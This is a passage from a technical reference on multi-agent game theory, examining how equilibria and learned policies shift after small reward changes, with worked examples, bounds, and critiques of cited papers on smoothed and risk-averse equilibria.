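It also gives looser bounds where it applies, because it counts ε-equilibria in which agents sometimes play bad actions. Suppose each player has two actions, one of which is better by 0.1 whatever the other player does. If each player picks the worse action half the time, each loses only 0.05 on average, so this is a 0.05-equilibrium at a distance of 1/2 from the exact one. Changing each payoff by at most 0.025 couldn't produce this behaviour, because it would narrow the 0.1 gap by at most 0.05. In general, Awasthi and colleagues show that Δ can't be smaller than ε unless both players use all their actions in every equilibrium.

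The table compares the two ways of bounding the distance from a new equilibrium to the nearest old one after a small payoff change δ. The figures in the middle column are converted from Awasthi and colleagues' constants. In the right-hand column, the figure for the meeting game comes from Balcan and Braverman's constant, and the others were calculated for this reference.

| Game | Using all 2δ-equilibria | Using only well-supported ones |
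|---|---|---|
| Each player has an action that is better by 1 | 2δ | 0 |
| Matching pennies with payoffs 0 and 1 | slightly over 2δ | δ |
| Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs 0, 0.5 and 1 | 8δ | 1.33δ |
| Stay at home or meet | no bound, because equilibria are far apart | 4δ |

Awasthi and colleagues also define a weaker version that allows several equilibria. It requires that at a distance of exactly Δ from any equilibrium, at least one player can gain ε or more by deviating. Suppose the rewards change gradually, by less than ε/2 in total, and the equilibrium moves continuously with them. At every moment, no player could gain ε or more by deviating from it in the original game, so it can never be at distance Δ from its starting point and must stay closer than that (an argument made for this reference). The argument does not cover an equilibrium that vanishes on the way.

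### What stability buys, and where it stops helping

Stability makes it possible to compute useful policies from inaccurate rewards. For games that are (ε/2, Δ)-perturbation-stable and don't have too many equilibria, Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that takes payoffs with errors of up to ε/6 and finds a well-supported ε-equilibrium of the true game. Because the game is stable, this is within Δ of a true equilibrium. Like the general method for finding approximate equilibria, the algorithm tries all small sets of actions, but stability reduces the size of the sets it has to try by a factor of about Δ² log(1 + 1/Δ).

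This advantage disappears if the condition is too loose. Balcan and Braverman consider games where all ε-equilibria lie within 8ε^(1/4) of a single equilibrium. They prove that finding an ε-equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding an (8ε)^(1/4)-equilibrium in arbitrary games. For ε = 0.00001, all ε-equilibria lie within 0.45 of the single equilibrium, and the corresponding error in arbitrary games is about 0.09.

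The proof hides an arbitrary game inside a stable one. It shrinks the payoffs of the arbitrary game by a factor of Δ/2 and gives each player one extra action, with payoffs that resemble matching pennies. In every approximate equilibrium, each player uses the extra action most of the time and plays the hidden game with a probability between Δ/2 and 4Δ. An incentive of Δ in the hidden game therefore shrinks three times, once through the payoffs and once through each player's probability of taking part:

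Δ × Δ/2 × Δ/2 × Δ/2 = Δ⁴/8.

This is where the fourth root comes from. The combined game counts as stable only because the players rarely enter its unstable part. When they do, a small reward change could still reverse their behavior there.

It may also be hard to tell how stable a game is. For constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that estimates the parameters of the strict version of stability to within constant factors. Its running time is polynomial in the number of actions for a fixed accuracy, but the exponent grows quickly as the accuracy improves.

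### Zero-sum Markov games

These results apply to one-shot games. In a Markov game, the relevant payoffs in each state are Q-values, which in general-sum games can change abruptly when the equilibrium the agents play later does. Zero-sum Markov games avoid this problem because their values are stable.

Song, Lee and Yang (2023), in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, use an inequality that supplies the missing link between incentives and distance. Take a zero-sum Markov game, and in each state treat the optimal Q-values as the payoffs of a one-shot game. The duality gap is the sum of what the two agents could gain in that one-shot game by deviating from their policies. For every game there is a constant c > 0 such that in every state

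duality gap ≥ c × distance to the nearest equilibrium.

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences in the action probabilities. Song and colleagues use the inequality to prove that a learning algorithm converges quickly. A separate argument, made for this reference, uses it to bound the effect of a reward change.

Suppose agent 2's rewards change by at most δ, and the agents play any equilibrium of the new game. Judged by the old rewards, agent 1 can't gain by deviating, and agent 2 can gain at most 2δ/(1−γ). The duality gap in any state is no larger than the sum of these gains, because an agent that goes on best-responding after its first action secures at least the optimal value of the next state. So in every state

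distance to the nearest old equilibrium ≤ 2δ / (c(1−γ)).

The new game doesn't have to be zero-sum, so the bound covers a change in agent 2's rewards alone. Unlike the rate for regular equilibria, it holds for changes of any size. But c depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small. In matching pennies where both agents play for stakes of s, c is about 1.41s. Near-ties between actions also make c small, so the bound allows the jumps that a tiny reward change can cause.

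### Strongly monotone games

When agents choose from a continuous range, as with a speed or a price, there is a condition that ensures a unique equilibrium and bounds its movement directly. Suppose each agent i chooses xᵢ, a number or a vector, from a convex set, and its payoff uᵢ is smooth and concave in its own choice. Let F(x) list the slopes of the agents' payoffs with respect to their own choices, with the signs reversed. The game is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if, for any two joint choices x and y,

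(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ |x − y|².

Loosely, each agent's payoff has to curve downwards in its own choice strongly enough that the agents' effects on one another can't offset the curvature. This condition is slightly stronger than one that Rosen used in 1965 to show that equilibria are unique.

Let x* be the equilibrium before a change in payoffs and x′ an equilibrium after it, and write F′ for the new slopes. In an equilibrium, no agent can improve its payoff by moving towards another allowed choice. As Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) explain in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, this condition is a variational inequality:

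F(x*) · (x′ − x*) ≥ 0 and F′(x′) · (x* − x′) ≥ 0.

Let e = F′(x′) − F(x′) be the change in the slopes at the new equilibrium. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(F(x′) − F(x*)) · (x′ − x*) ≤ −e · (x′ − x*) ≤ |e| |x′ − x*|.

By strong monotonicity, the left side is at least μ|x′ − x*|². Therefore

|x′ − x*| ≤ |e|/μ.

If the original game is strongly monotone, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in the payoff gradients divided by the monotonicity constant. The game with the changed reward does not have to be strongly monotone.

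Parise and Ozdaglar apply this approach to network games, in which each agent's payoff depends on its own choice and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' choices. In Theorem 4, they show that the equilibrium is Lipschitz in the game's parameters under a weaker condition than strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires the sum of (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) over all agents to be at least a fixed multiple of |x − y|² for any two joint choices x and y. The weaker condition requires this only of the largest term in the sum.

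They also give checkable conditions on the network. One requires the smallest curvature of any agent's payoff in its own choice to exceed the strongest effect of the sum of its neighbours' choices, multiplied by the network's spectral norm, which measures how much the network can amplify a set of choices. Another replaces the spectral norm with the largest total influence on any one agent, and suits networks in which each agent responds to only a few others.

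### A worked example with two agents

Take two agents with the payoffs

u₁ = −x₁²/2 + b·x₁x₂,

u₂ = −x₂²/2 + b·x₁x₂ + θx₂,

where b lies between 0 and 1. The two might be firms whose research efforts make each other's more productive. The parameter θ is an extra reward for agent 2's effort and doesn't appear in agent 1's payoff. Setting each slope to zero gives the best responses x₁ = b·x₂ and x₂ = b·x₁ + θ, and hence

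x₁ = bθ/(1−b²), x₂ = θ/(1−b²).

For each unit of θ, agent 1 raises its equilibrium effort by 0.67 at b = 0.5 and by 4.7 at b = 0.9. Agent 2 first raises its effort by θ, agent 1 responds by raising its own by bθ, agent 2 then adds b²θ, and so on. At b = 1 these increases no longer shrink, so there is no equilibrium unless θ is 0.

The monotonicity constant is 1 − b, so the general bound on the joint movement of both agents is θ/(1−b). For θ = 1, the bound is 2 at b = 0.5 and 10 at b = 0.9, while the actual movements are 1.5 and 7.1. Agent 1's payoff rises from 0 to 0.22 at b = 0.5 and to 11.2 at b = 0.9, although its payoff function hasn't changed.

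Opposed interests reduce the effect. If the shared term in agent 2's payoff is −b·x₁x₂ instead, agent 2 reduces its effort when agent 1 increases its effort. Agent 1's effort then changes by b/(1+b²) per unit of θ, which is never more than 1/2, and the monotonicity constant is 1 for every b.

The bound uses the change in slopes because even a small change in payoffs can have very steep slopes, as in the earlier ripple example. If we only know that u₂ changes by at most δ, the bound is weaker. In any new equilibrium without randomisation, agent 2's choice gives a payoff within 2δ of the optimum under its old payoff function. That payoff falls by half the squared distance from the best response, so the choice is within 2√δ of the best response, and agent 1 moves by at most 2b√δ/(1−b²). For δ = 0.01 and b = 0.5, this limit is 0.13, compared with 0.0067 if θ itself changes by 0.01 (all figures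 for this example were calculated for this reference).

### Why Markov games rarely qualify

No game in which agents choose probabilities over finitely many actions is strongly monotone, even if it is one-shot. If two joint policies differ only in agent 2's part, the slopes of agent 2's expected payoff are the same at both, because that payoff is linear in agent 2's own probabilities. The left side of the definition is then 0 and the right side is positive, so the required inequality fails.

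With several states, an agent's value may not be concave in its own policy. Suppose agent 2 earns 1 only if it goes left in one state and left again in the next. Ignoring discounting, its value is the product of its probabilities of going left in the two states. Always going left earns 1 and never going left earns 0, but the policy halfway between them earns 0.25, less than their average of 0.5. Song and colleagues give this lack of concavity as the reason methods for one-shot zero-sum games don't carry over directly to zero-sum Markov games.

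Strong monotonicity can hold in a Markov game if the agents choose actions from continuous ranges and none of them can affect the next state. Each state is then a separate one-shot game with the rewards as payoffs. If all of these games are strongly monotone, the bound |e|/μ applies in every state, with no factor for the horizon. For games with finitely many actions, the usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a term to each agent's payoff that is strictly concave in that agent's own action probabilities.

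## Smoothed decision rules and the bounds they give

Regularisation replaces the best response with a smoother rule, under which an agent takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones. If a small reward change reverses the ranking of two nearly equal actions, the agent's action probabilities then shift slightly, whereas a best-responding agent would switch from one action to the other.

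### The logit response

The most common rule of this kind is the logit response, or softmax. An agent with Q-values Q(a) plays action a with probability

π(a) = exp(λQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(λQ(b)),

where λ > 0 is its precision. At λ close to 0 the agent picks almost uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. With two actions, it picks the first with probability σ(λ × lead), where the lead is the first Q-value minus the second and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

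Entropy regularisation leads to the same rule. As Gonzales and colleagues point out, the logit probabilities maximise

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) + S(π)/λ, with S(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a).

The entropy S is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and log n if it picks uniformly among n actions, so the agent in effect receives a bonus for randomising.

The slope of σ is never more than 1/4. If no Q-value changes by more than η, the lead changes by at most 2η, and so the probability changes by at most λη/2. The same limit holds for the total variation distance when there are more than two actions. (This limit and the other calculations in this section were made for this reference, except where a source is named.)

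This gives a link from δ to d that the bounds on agent 1's value lacked. Suppose agent 1 keeps its policy and agent 2's rewards change by δ. Agent 2's regularised Q-values change by at most δ/(1−γ), so its smoothed policy moves by at most

d = λδ / (2(1−γ))

in every state. With λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, d is 0.05, the figure assumed earlier, and agent 1's value changes by at most 5 if its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

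In the game where agent 2 slightly preferred Left to Right, raising its payoff for Right by 0.02 moved both agents' policies by the maximum distance of 1. If both agents use the logit response with λ = 10, agent 2's probability of Left falls only from 0.525 to 0.475, and agent 1's probability of Up falls from 0.62 to 0.38. Agent 1's policy changes about five times as much as agent 2's because its choice of action affects its payoff more.

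### When the responses feed back on each other

In that game, agent 2's preference didn't depend on agent 1. Usually each agent's policy affects the other's Q-values, so a small shift in one policy can grow as the agents respond to each other. A quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, is a set of policies in which each is the smoothed response to the others. Even though each response is smooth, the equilibrium may not change smoothly with the rewards.

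Take two agents that each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. If agent 2 picks the first action with probability p, that action is worth p to agent 1 and the other is worth 1 − p. The game is symmetric and each agent's response rises with the other's probability, so in equilibrium both use the same p, and

p = σ(λ(2p − 1)).

One solution is always p = 1/2, where the right-hand side is steepest, with slope λ/2. The right-hand side crosses the line p once for λ up to 2 and three times for larger λ, so sharper agents have several equilibria again.

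In the table, the bonus is an extra reward agent 2 gets whenever it picks the second action. The last column gives the bonus size at which the equilibrium near the first action disappears.

| Precision λ | Probability of the first action in each equilibrium | Best equilibrium payoff per agent | Bonus that removes the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none, since it doesn't exist |
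| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none, since it doesn't exist |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.5, 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 10 | almost 0, 0.5, almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.88 |
| No smoothing | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 4, agent 1's probability of the first action is still 0.90 just before agent 2's bonus reaches the threshold of 0.49. Just after the threshold, that probability is 0.02 in the only remaining equilibrium. So moderate smoothing doesn't prevent jumps, and in this game it makes one happen at a smaller bonus than without smoothing.

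Below λ = 2 there is a real bound, and it covers any one-shot game for two agents with payoffs between 0 and 1. If agent 1's policy moves by d₁, agent 2's expected payoffs change by at most d₁, plus δ for the change in its rewards. Writing b for λ/2, the limit on each logit response gives

d₂ ≤ b(δ + d₁) and d₁ ≤ b·d₂,

and therefore

d₂ ≤ bδ/(1−b²) and d₁ ≤ b²δ/(1−b²).

The feedback works as in the earlier example of two firms whose research efforts reinforce each other. Agent 1's policy moves by at most 0.33δ at λ = 1 and 9.3δ at λ = 1.9. At λ = 2 the equilibrium of the coordination game is still unique, but it isn't Lipschitz. A bonus of 0.001 for agent 2 moves agent 1's probability by 0.057.

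The limit on λ is unnecessary in zero-sum games because their payoff terms cancel in the test for strong monotonicity, leaving only the curvature from the entropy. If agent 2's rewards in a one-shot zero-sum game change by δ, its policy moves by at most λδ/2 and agent 1's by at most λδ/4. These bounds hold for any λ, even if the changed game is no longer zero-sum.

### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, obtain a similar cancellation in general-sum games by making agents cautious about one another. In their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which Gonzales and colleagues call "risk-sensitive", each agent judges a policy as if an imaginary opponent could shift the other agents' action probabilities against it. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the policies those agents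 actually use. Agent i's policy πᵢ minimises

max over p of { −uᵢ(πᵢ, p) − D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τ } − S(πᵢ)/λ,

where uᵢ is its expected payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies, p for the imaginary opponent's version of them, and D for the penalty. A larger τ makes the penalty cheaper, and hence the agent more risk-averse. At τ = 0 the agent simply uses its expected payoff.

A common choice of D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The maximum is then (1/τ) log E[exp(−τuᵢ)]. Suppose hunting a stag pays 4 if a partner joins in and 0 if it doesn't, while hunting a hare always pays 2. A risk-neutral agent prefers the stag if the probability that the partner joins is above 0.5. A risk-averse agent with τ = 1 prefers the stag only if that probability is above 0.88.

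To see why risk aversion can make the equilibrium unique, treat each imaginary opponent as a player in its own right. An agent and its opponent have exactly opposed interests in the agent's payoffs, so those payoffs cancel in the monotonicity test, whatever they are. Only the penalties connect the two halves of this larger game. If D is half the squared distance between p and π₋ᵢ, the larger game for two agents is strongly monotone whenever

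λ < 4τ.

The condition doesn't involve the payoffs. An agent can therefore respond quite sharply if it is also risk-averse enough, and a risk-neutral agent can't meet the condition at any precision. This fits Mazumdar and colleagues' result that, for suitable degrees of risk aversion and smoothing, agents can compute such equilibria efficiently for any payoffs. They proved it for one-shot games and Markov games with a fixed number of steps, and tested the method on matching pennies and a small grid game with a cliff.

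*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the approach to discounted two-player games. It combines strong monotonicity, which holds for every set of Q-values, with a contraction property, meaning that updating two sets of Q-values brings them closer together. With both properties, the paper's Q-learning algorithm converges to this kind of equilibrium.

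The same two properties would bound the effect of a reward change. Suppose each update shrinks the largest gap between two sets of Q-values by a factor κ < 1. A reward change of size δ adds at most δ to the gap. By the argument used earlier for fixed policies, the equilibrium Q-values then change by at most δ/(1−κ), even in a general-sum game. If the policies are Lipschitz in the Q-values, they change by at most a constant times this amount.

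### An algorithm for many states

Mazumdar and colleagues' method needs a way to generalise when there are too many states to visit. Gonzales and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of d features, which makes the Q-values linear too. Before each episode, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits Q-values to the data collected so far, adds a bonus for situations that are rare in the data, and computes the smoothed, risk-averse equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game. The value of this equilibrium is a training target for the step before. The agents then play the episode with the new policies. The algorithm follows an earlier one by Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo, which computes a Nash equilibrium instead of the smoothed, risk-averse one.

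They measure performance by summing, over K episodes, the most that any agent could have gained by switching to its smoothed best response. Apart from logarithmic factors and errors in the computation, this sum grows no faster than

L·B·√(K d³ H³),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, B is the largest possible regularised value, and L measures how strongly the agents' aversion to uncertainty about the next state amplifies errors. For many common risk measures L is 1. The average over episodes therefore tends to zero as K grows, if the computation is exact.

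Smoothing increases B to H(1 + (log n)/λ) for agents with n actions. With six actions, this increase multiplies the bound by 2.8 at λ = 1 and by 19 at λ = 0.1.

### The policy bound and its assumptions

Gonzales and colleagues' stability result says that if two sets of Q-values differ by at most η, the equilibrium policies differ by at most

(c/μ) η,

measured as a summed absolute difference, where c is a constant. For entropy-based smoothing and risk aversion, they give μ = 1/λ + τ². According to this formula, less precise and more risk-averse agents have more stable policies.

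The text accompanying the formula reverses the effects of both parameters. Gonzales and colleagues write that a larger ε, their symbol for λ, means stronger regularisation and that a smaller τ means greater risk aversion. This mismatch appears in both the preprint and the version published in *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. Their definitions agree with the formula, since they introduce ε as a precision and describe τ → ∞ as the worst-case limit. One appendix also treats a larger τ as more risk-averse, while another treats it as less risk-averse.

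The experiments seem to follow the text rather than the printed definition. Agents with τ of 0.05 or less ended up hunting hares, but the printed definition would make them almost risk-neutral, so they would prefer the stag if the partner joined with a probability above 0.525. The reported precision of 0.05 also looks like a weight on the entropy rather than a precision. A precision of 0.05 would make an agent choose the better of two actions only 55% of the time, even if that action were worth 4 more.

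The τ² term is doubtful as well. If an agent's payoffs don't depend on the other agents' actions, its risk-adjusted loss is linear in its own probabilities, so risk aversion adds no curvature. In general, only the 1/λ of curvature from the entropy is certain.

The claim of uniqueness is a bigger problem. Gonzales and colleagues say that the equilibrium is "unique by construction", and they claim in an appendix that every finite game has a unique quantal response equilibrium at any positive precision. The coordination game is a counterexample because it has three at λ = 4. Adding a very small amount of risk aversion wouldn't remove any of them, because each varies smoothly with τ near 0.

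The bound depends on Assumption 3, in another appendix, which requires each agent's objective to be strongly concave and states that this yields a unique equilibrium. But strong concavity in an agent's own policy ensures only that its best response is unique. Ensuring a unique equilibrium requires a condition on all the agents together, such as the strong monotonicity that Zhang and Mazumdar use. Under strong monotonicity, a bound of the form c/μ is justified, where μ is the monotonicity constant of the whole game.

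### From policies to values over several steps

Gonzales and colleagues extend the policy bound to values over H steps. Suppose that at every step the estimated Q-values are within η of those in the true equilibrium. If L = 1 and no Q-value exceeds H, the values differ by at most

c H² η / μ.

One factor of H comes from summing the policy errors over all steps, and the other from the largest reward an error can affect. If L is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with H.

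Replacing η with δ does not turn this into a bound on the effect of a reward change, because η has to limit the error at every step, and a reward change of δ guarantees this only at the last one. There the new rewards shift the policies slightly, which changes the values that the agents expect one step earlier. The Q-values at that earlier step therefore change by more than δ, which shifts the policies further, and so on back to the first step.

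If Eₕ is the largest change in any equilibrium Q-value at step h, and Rₕ is the largest total reward available from that step on, then for L = 1

Eₕ₋₁ ≤ δ + (1 + cRₕ/μ) Eₕ.

With c/μ = 1, rewards between 0 and 1, δ = 0.01, and the entropy bonus left out of Rₕ, the bounds on the change are 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.41, 2.06 and 12.4, counting back from the last step. Total reward over six steps can't exceed 6, so the bound of 12.4 rules nothing out. Actual changes may be much smaller, but smoothing each step separately doesn't guarantee that. The contraction in Zhang and Mazumdar's setting would stop this growth in the bound.

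### Experiments with unreliable partners

Gonzales and colleagues compared their algorithm with the Nash version and with a version that had smoothing but no risk aversion. In the first game, two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid, pick up stags or hares, and then interact. Each gets 4 if both hold a stag and 2 if both hold a hare. If they hold different animals, the one with the stag gets 0 and the other gets 2. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of 75 steps each.

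The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stags and earned a team return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse pairs learned to hunt hares and earned about 20. Pairs trained with either comparison algorithm also hunted stags and earned returns between those two.

One partner was then made to repeat a fixed action part of the time. The hare hunters kept most of their return no matter how often this happened, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these results are relative to each pair's starting return, so a pair that falls from 60 to 20 still earns as much as a pair that stays at 20.

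The evidence from the second game, Overcooked, is stronger because risk aversion reduced performance only slightly in training. Two agents cook and deliver onion soup in a small shared kitchen. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return. The least risk-averse agents and both comparison algorithms kept less than 40%.

Gonzales and colleagues also used cross-play, pairing agents that had trained separately under different algorithms. At moderate risk aversion, their agent earned two to three times as much as its Nash-trained partner. An agent with smoothing but no risk aversion did about as well as the Nash agent, so they attribute the advantage to risk aversion.

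That comparison is hard to interpret. Both cooks get the same reward for each delivery, so any gap between their rewards must come from the extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The risk-averse agent evidently did more of these steps, but the pair didn't necessarily deliver more soup. The number of training runs is also unclear, since the caption for the training curves gives five random seeds and the appendix gives one.

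These experiments suggest that smoothing alone gives agent 1 little protection when its partner's behaviour changes, even though it prevents abrupt changes in agent 1's own policy. However, none of them changed a reward function. A partner that repeats a fixed action is a rough substitute for one with new rewards, which would act with a purpose and keep adapting to agent 1.

### What smoothing costs

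An agent that uses the logit response gives up some reward. Because its entropy bonus is between 0 and (log n)/λ, it could gain at most (log n)/λ in a one-shot game by switching to an exact best response. In a discounted Markov game, the most it could gain is (log n)/(λ(1−γ)). A smoothed equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the original game, with ε equal to the bound for that type of game.

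The bound on how much an agent responds to a change in its Q-values is proportional to λ, and the bound on its loss is proportional to 1/λ. As λ grows, the loss goes to zero, but the stability bound becomes too large to be useful. Smoothing therefore cannot give both a useful stability bound and an exact Nash equilibrium.

The loss can also be much larger for the other agent. In the game with Left and Right, agent 1 earned 1 in the original Nash equilibrium but earns only 0.03 with λ = 10, because agent 2's payoffs from the two actions differ so little that it picks almost at random. The reward change then lowers agent 1's payoff by only 0.05, but that payoff had already fallen by 0.97.

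In the coordination game, the agents earn less because the equilibrium is unique. The two actions are interchangeable, so if one equilibrium favours the first action, another favours the second. A unique equilibrium must therefore give both actions equal probability, and the agents then match only half the time and earn 0.5 each. This is true of any rule that doesn't distinguish between the actions, with or without risk aversion. To coordinate reliably, agents need either several equilibria or some way to distinguish the actions that doesn't depend on the rewards, such as a convention.

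### How people respond to their own payoffs

Quantal response equilibrium, which began as a model of human behaviour, differs from Nash equilibrium in its predictions of how a player reacts to a change in its own rewards. In the earlier matching pennies example, raising agent 2's payoff for a successful Tails from 1 to 2 changed only agent 1's Nash policy.

With the logit response, both policies change. Each column gives the probability that the agent shows the side named.

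| After the payoff rises from 1 to 2 | Agent 1: Heads | Agent 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Logit, λ = 5 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Agent 2 now favours the side that gives it more reward. Agent 1 shows Heads less often in response, but still too often for agent 2 to be indifferent.

In 1995, Jack Ochs reported laboratory experiments with asymmetric games of this type in which subjects' choices did respond to their own payoffs. This own-payoff effect is the most common departure from Nash predictions in matching pennies games. Goeree and Holt, whose work Gonzales and colleagues cite as support for quantal response models, found it even among people who played only once. In a later series of games in China, however, row players with very unequal payoffs showed essentially no such effect.

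The logit model has done worse at predicting the effect of payoff size. In the model, multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as multiplying λ by five. In the table, this would move agent 2's probability of Tails from 0.56 to 0.52, although the Nash equilibrium stays the same. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested for this effect in a set of asymmetric games and found little support for it. A version of the model that allows for differences between people fitted the data significantly better.

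If agent 2 is a program with a fixed λ, doubling all its rewards always makes its logit response twice as sensitive to differences between its original Q-values. In the coordination game, doubling both agents' rewards at λ = 1.5 has the same effect as raising λ to 3, which increases the number of equilibria from one to three.

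## What learning algorithms reach after a reward change

When a game has three equilibria, as the coordination game can, a bound on how far each one moves doesn't tell us which one the agents will reach. That depends on where they start, how large their learning steps are and how much they explore. Some learners never settle at an equilibrium at all. (Calculations in this section without a named source were made for this reference.)

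### A small change that starts a cycle

In the game with θ from Candogan and colleagues, agent 2 receives a reward of θ when both agents play B. Suppose the agents learn by better response. At each step, one agent, picked at random, switches to an action that gives it a higher reward against the other's current action, if such an action exists. If θ is above 0, both agents eventually play B and continue to do so.

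If agent 2's payoff falls from θ to −θ, it switches from B to A. Agent 1 then does better by switching to A, after which agent 2 does better by returning to B, and then agent 1 does too, which brings them back to where they started. Candogan and colleagues point out that at one stage of this cycle an agent can gain 2 by switching. Therefore, however small θ is, play never stays within a set of ε-equilibria for any ε below 2, even though the gain from leaving the old equilibrium was only θ.

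The agents spend a quarter of the time at each joint action on average. For θ = 0.01, agent 2 earns about 0.25 per step and agent 1 earns 0.75. In the new game's only equilibrium, agent 2 would earn 0 and agent 1 would earn 0.67, so the cycle is better for both. Agent 1 still earns much less than the 2 it earned before the change.

A second example from Candogan and colleagues uses fictitious play, in which each agent plays a best response to how often the other has used each action so far. As in rock-paper-scissors, each action beats one other: C beats A, A beats B and B beats C. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, but a tie also gives each agent 1. Every tie is an equilibrium, and fictitious play converges to one of them. If a tie gives each agent 1 − θ instead, the only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action a third of the time, and fictitious play doesn't converge to it.

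Suppose θ = 0.01 and both agents start with A. They then play C for about 100 rounds, B for about 9,900 and A for about 980,000, and each later phase is about 100 times as long as the one before. An experimenter who stopped after 5,000 rounds would conclude that the agents had settled on B. Because they always switch together, each earns 0.99 per round, compared with 0.66 in equilibrium.

Both agents' payoffs change in this example, but lowering only agent 2's payoff for ties is enough to start such a cycle. Agent 2 then switches actions first each time, and agent 1 follows.

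In both examples, an agent is nearly indifferent between two actions. Candogan and colleagues note that if no agent is indifferent at any joint action, a small enough payoff change doesn't alter how any agent ranks its actions, so better response behaves as it did before.

### Learners that leave an unchanged equilibrium

A reward change can also affect learning without changing the equilibrium. For example, two agents might play ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Each agent repeatedly multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × the action's expected payoff), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

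If agent 2's payoff for a tie changes from 0 to a small ε, the only equilibrium is still for both agents to play each action a third of the time, and agent 1's value there is still 0.

To see what the learners do, let xᵢ and yᵢ be the two agents' action probabilities and define

H = −⅓ Σ log xᵢ − ⅓ Σ log yᵢ,

which is smallest at the equilibrium and grows as the policies move away from it. If ties pay agent 1 ε₁ and agent 2 ε₂, then for very small steps

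dH/dt = (ε₁ + ε₂)(m − ⅓),

where m is the probability of a tie under the current policies and one unit of time is 1/η updates. In the original game both tie payoffs are 0, so H is constant and the agents circle the equilibrium without getting closer or further away.

After the change, ε₁ + ε₂ = ε and H is no longer constant. Close to the equilibrium, deviations eventually grow at a rate of |ε|/6, whether agent 2's payoff for a tie rose or fell. For ε = 0.1, they grow by about 20% per cycle around the equilibrium.

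A larger step size also makes the agents drift away from the equilibrium faster. Steps of size η add η/6 to the growth rate, even in the original game. In an experiment with η = 0.1, the agents would drift away with or without the reward change, and a change of ε = 0.1 would only double the rate. Without a control run, an experimenter might attribute the whole drift to the reward change.

In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs for ties. They showed that if the two tie payoffs are equal and opposite, the regular orbits can become chaotic, even though the game is still zero-sum and H is still constant. Two runs from almost identical starting policies then end up far apart.

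### When exploration decides the outcome

A reward change may have almost no effect until the agents explore more. Suppose two agents play the coordination game in which each gets 1 for matching, and they gradually adjust their policies towards logit responses with precision λ = 4. They start near the equilibrium in which both usually play the first action. Agent 2 then gets a bonus of 0.1 for playing the second. The old equilibrium still exists for any bonus below 0.49, so the agents stay close to it, and agent 1 continues to play the first action with probability 0.98.

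Suppose the operator now lowers λ to 1 for a while, which makes both agents explore more. At λ = 1 there is only one equilibrium, and the bonus makes it slightly favour the second action, so Agent 1 plays the first action with probability 0.48. If λ then rises slowly back to 4, the agents follow this equilibrium as it shifts further toward the second action, and Agent 1 ends up playing the first action with probability 0.02.

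After the extra exploration, the rewards and final precision are the same as before, but agent 1's policy has almost reversed. Leonardos and Piliouras have analysed such abrupt transitions, which occur as agents vary their exploration rates. Retraining often restarts exploration, so training agents from scratch after a reward change may give a different result from continuing to train the old policies.

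### Better response in near-potential games

Learning is more predictable in games that are close to a potential game. The maximum pairwise difference measures the distance between two games as the largest difference in what an agent gains by switching its action alone. Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game has h joint actions and is at distance ρ from the nearest potential game, better response with the agent to move picked at random eventually stays within the set of ρh-equilibria.

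In the proof, agents that never settle must eventually return to an earlier joint action, and every switch on the way raises the payoff of the agent that makes it. In a potential game, the gains around any closed path add up to 0. Each gain in the actual game differs by at most ρ from the corresponding gain in the potential game, and a path without repetitions has at most h steps. The gains in the actual game therefore add up to at most ρh, and since none is negative, no single gain can exceed ρh.

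In the game with θ, the gains around the cycle add up to 4 + θ over four steps, so the game is at a distance of at least 1 from any potential game. This distance is why the theorem didn't rule out the cycle. It was almost the same before the change.

Suppose two agents share a reward function in a one-shot game, and agent 2's rewards then change by at most δ. If the halfway reward described earlier is the potential function, then ρ ≤ δ, so better response ends in a δh-equilibrium. With ten actions per agent, this bound allows an agent to gain up to 100δ by changing only its own action. The bound is δ if an operator instead picks the joint action with the highest halfway reward.

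The theorem limits how much the agents could gain by switching policies, but it doesn't ensure that they stop switching. For example, if both agents get 0.01 for matching and 0 otherwise, and agent 2's reward changes to 0.01 for not matching and 0 for matching, then agent 1 keeps switching to match agent 2, and agent 2 keeps switching away, forever. Each switch gains at most 0.01 but changes an agent's policy by the maximum distance.

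### Noisy choices and the long run

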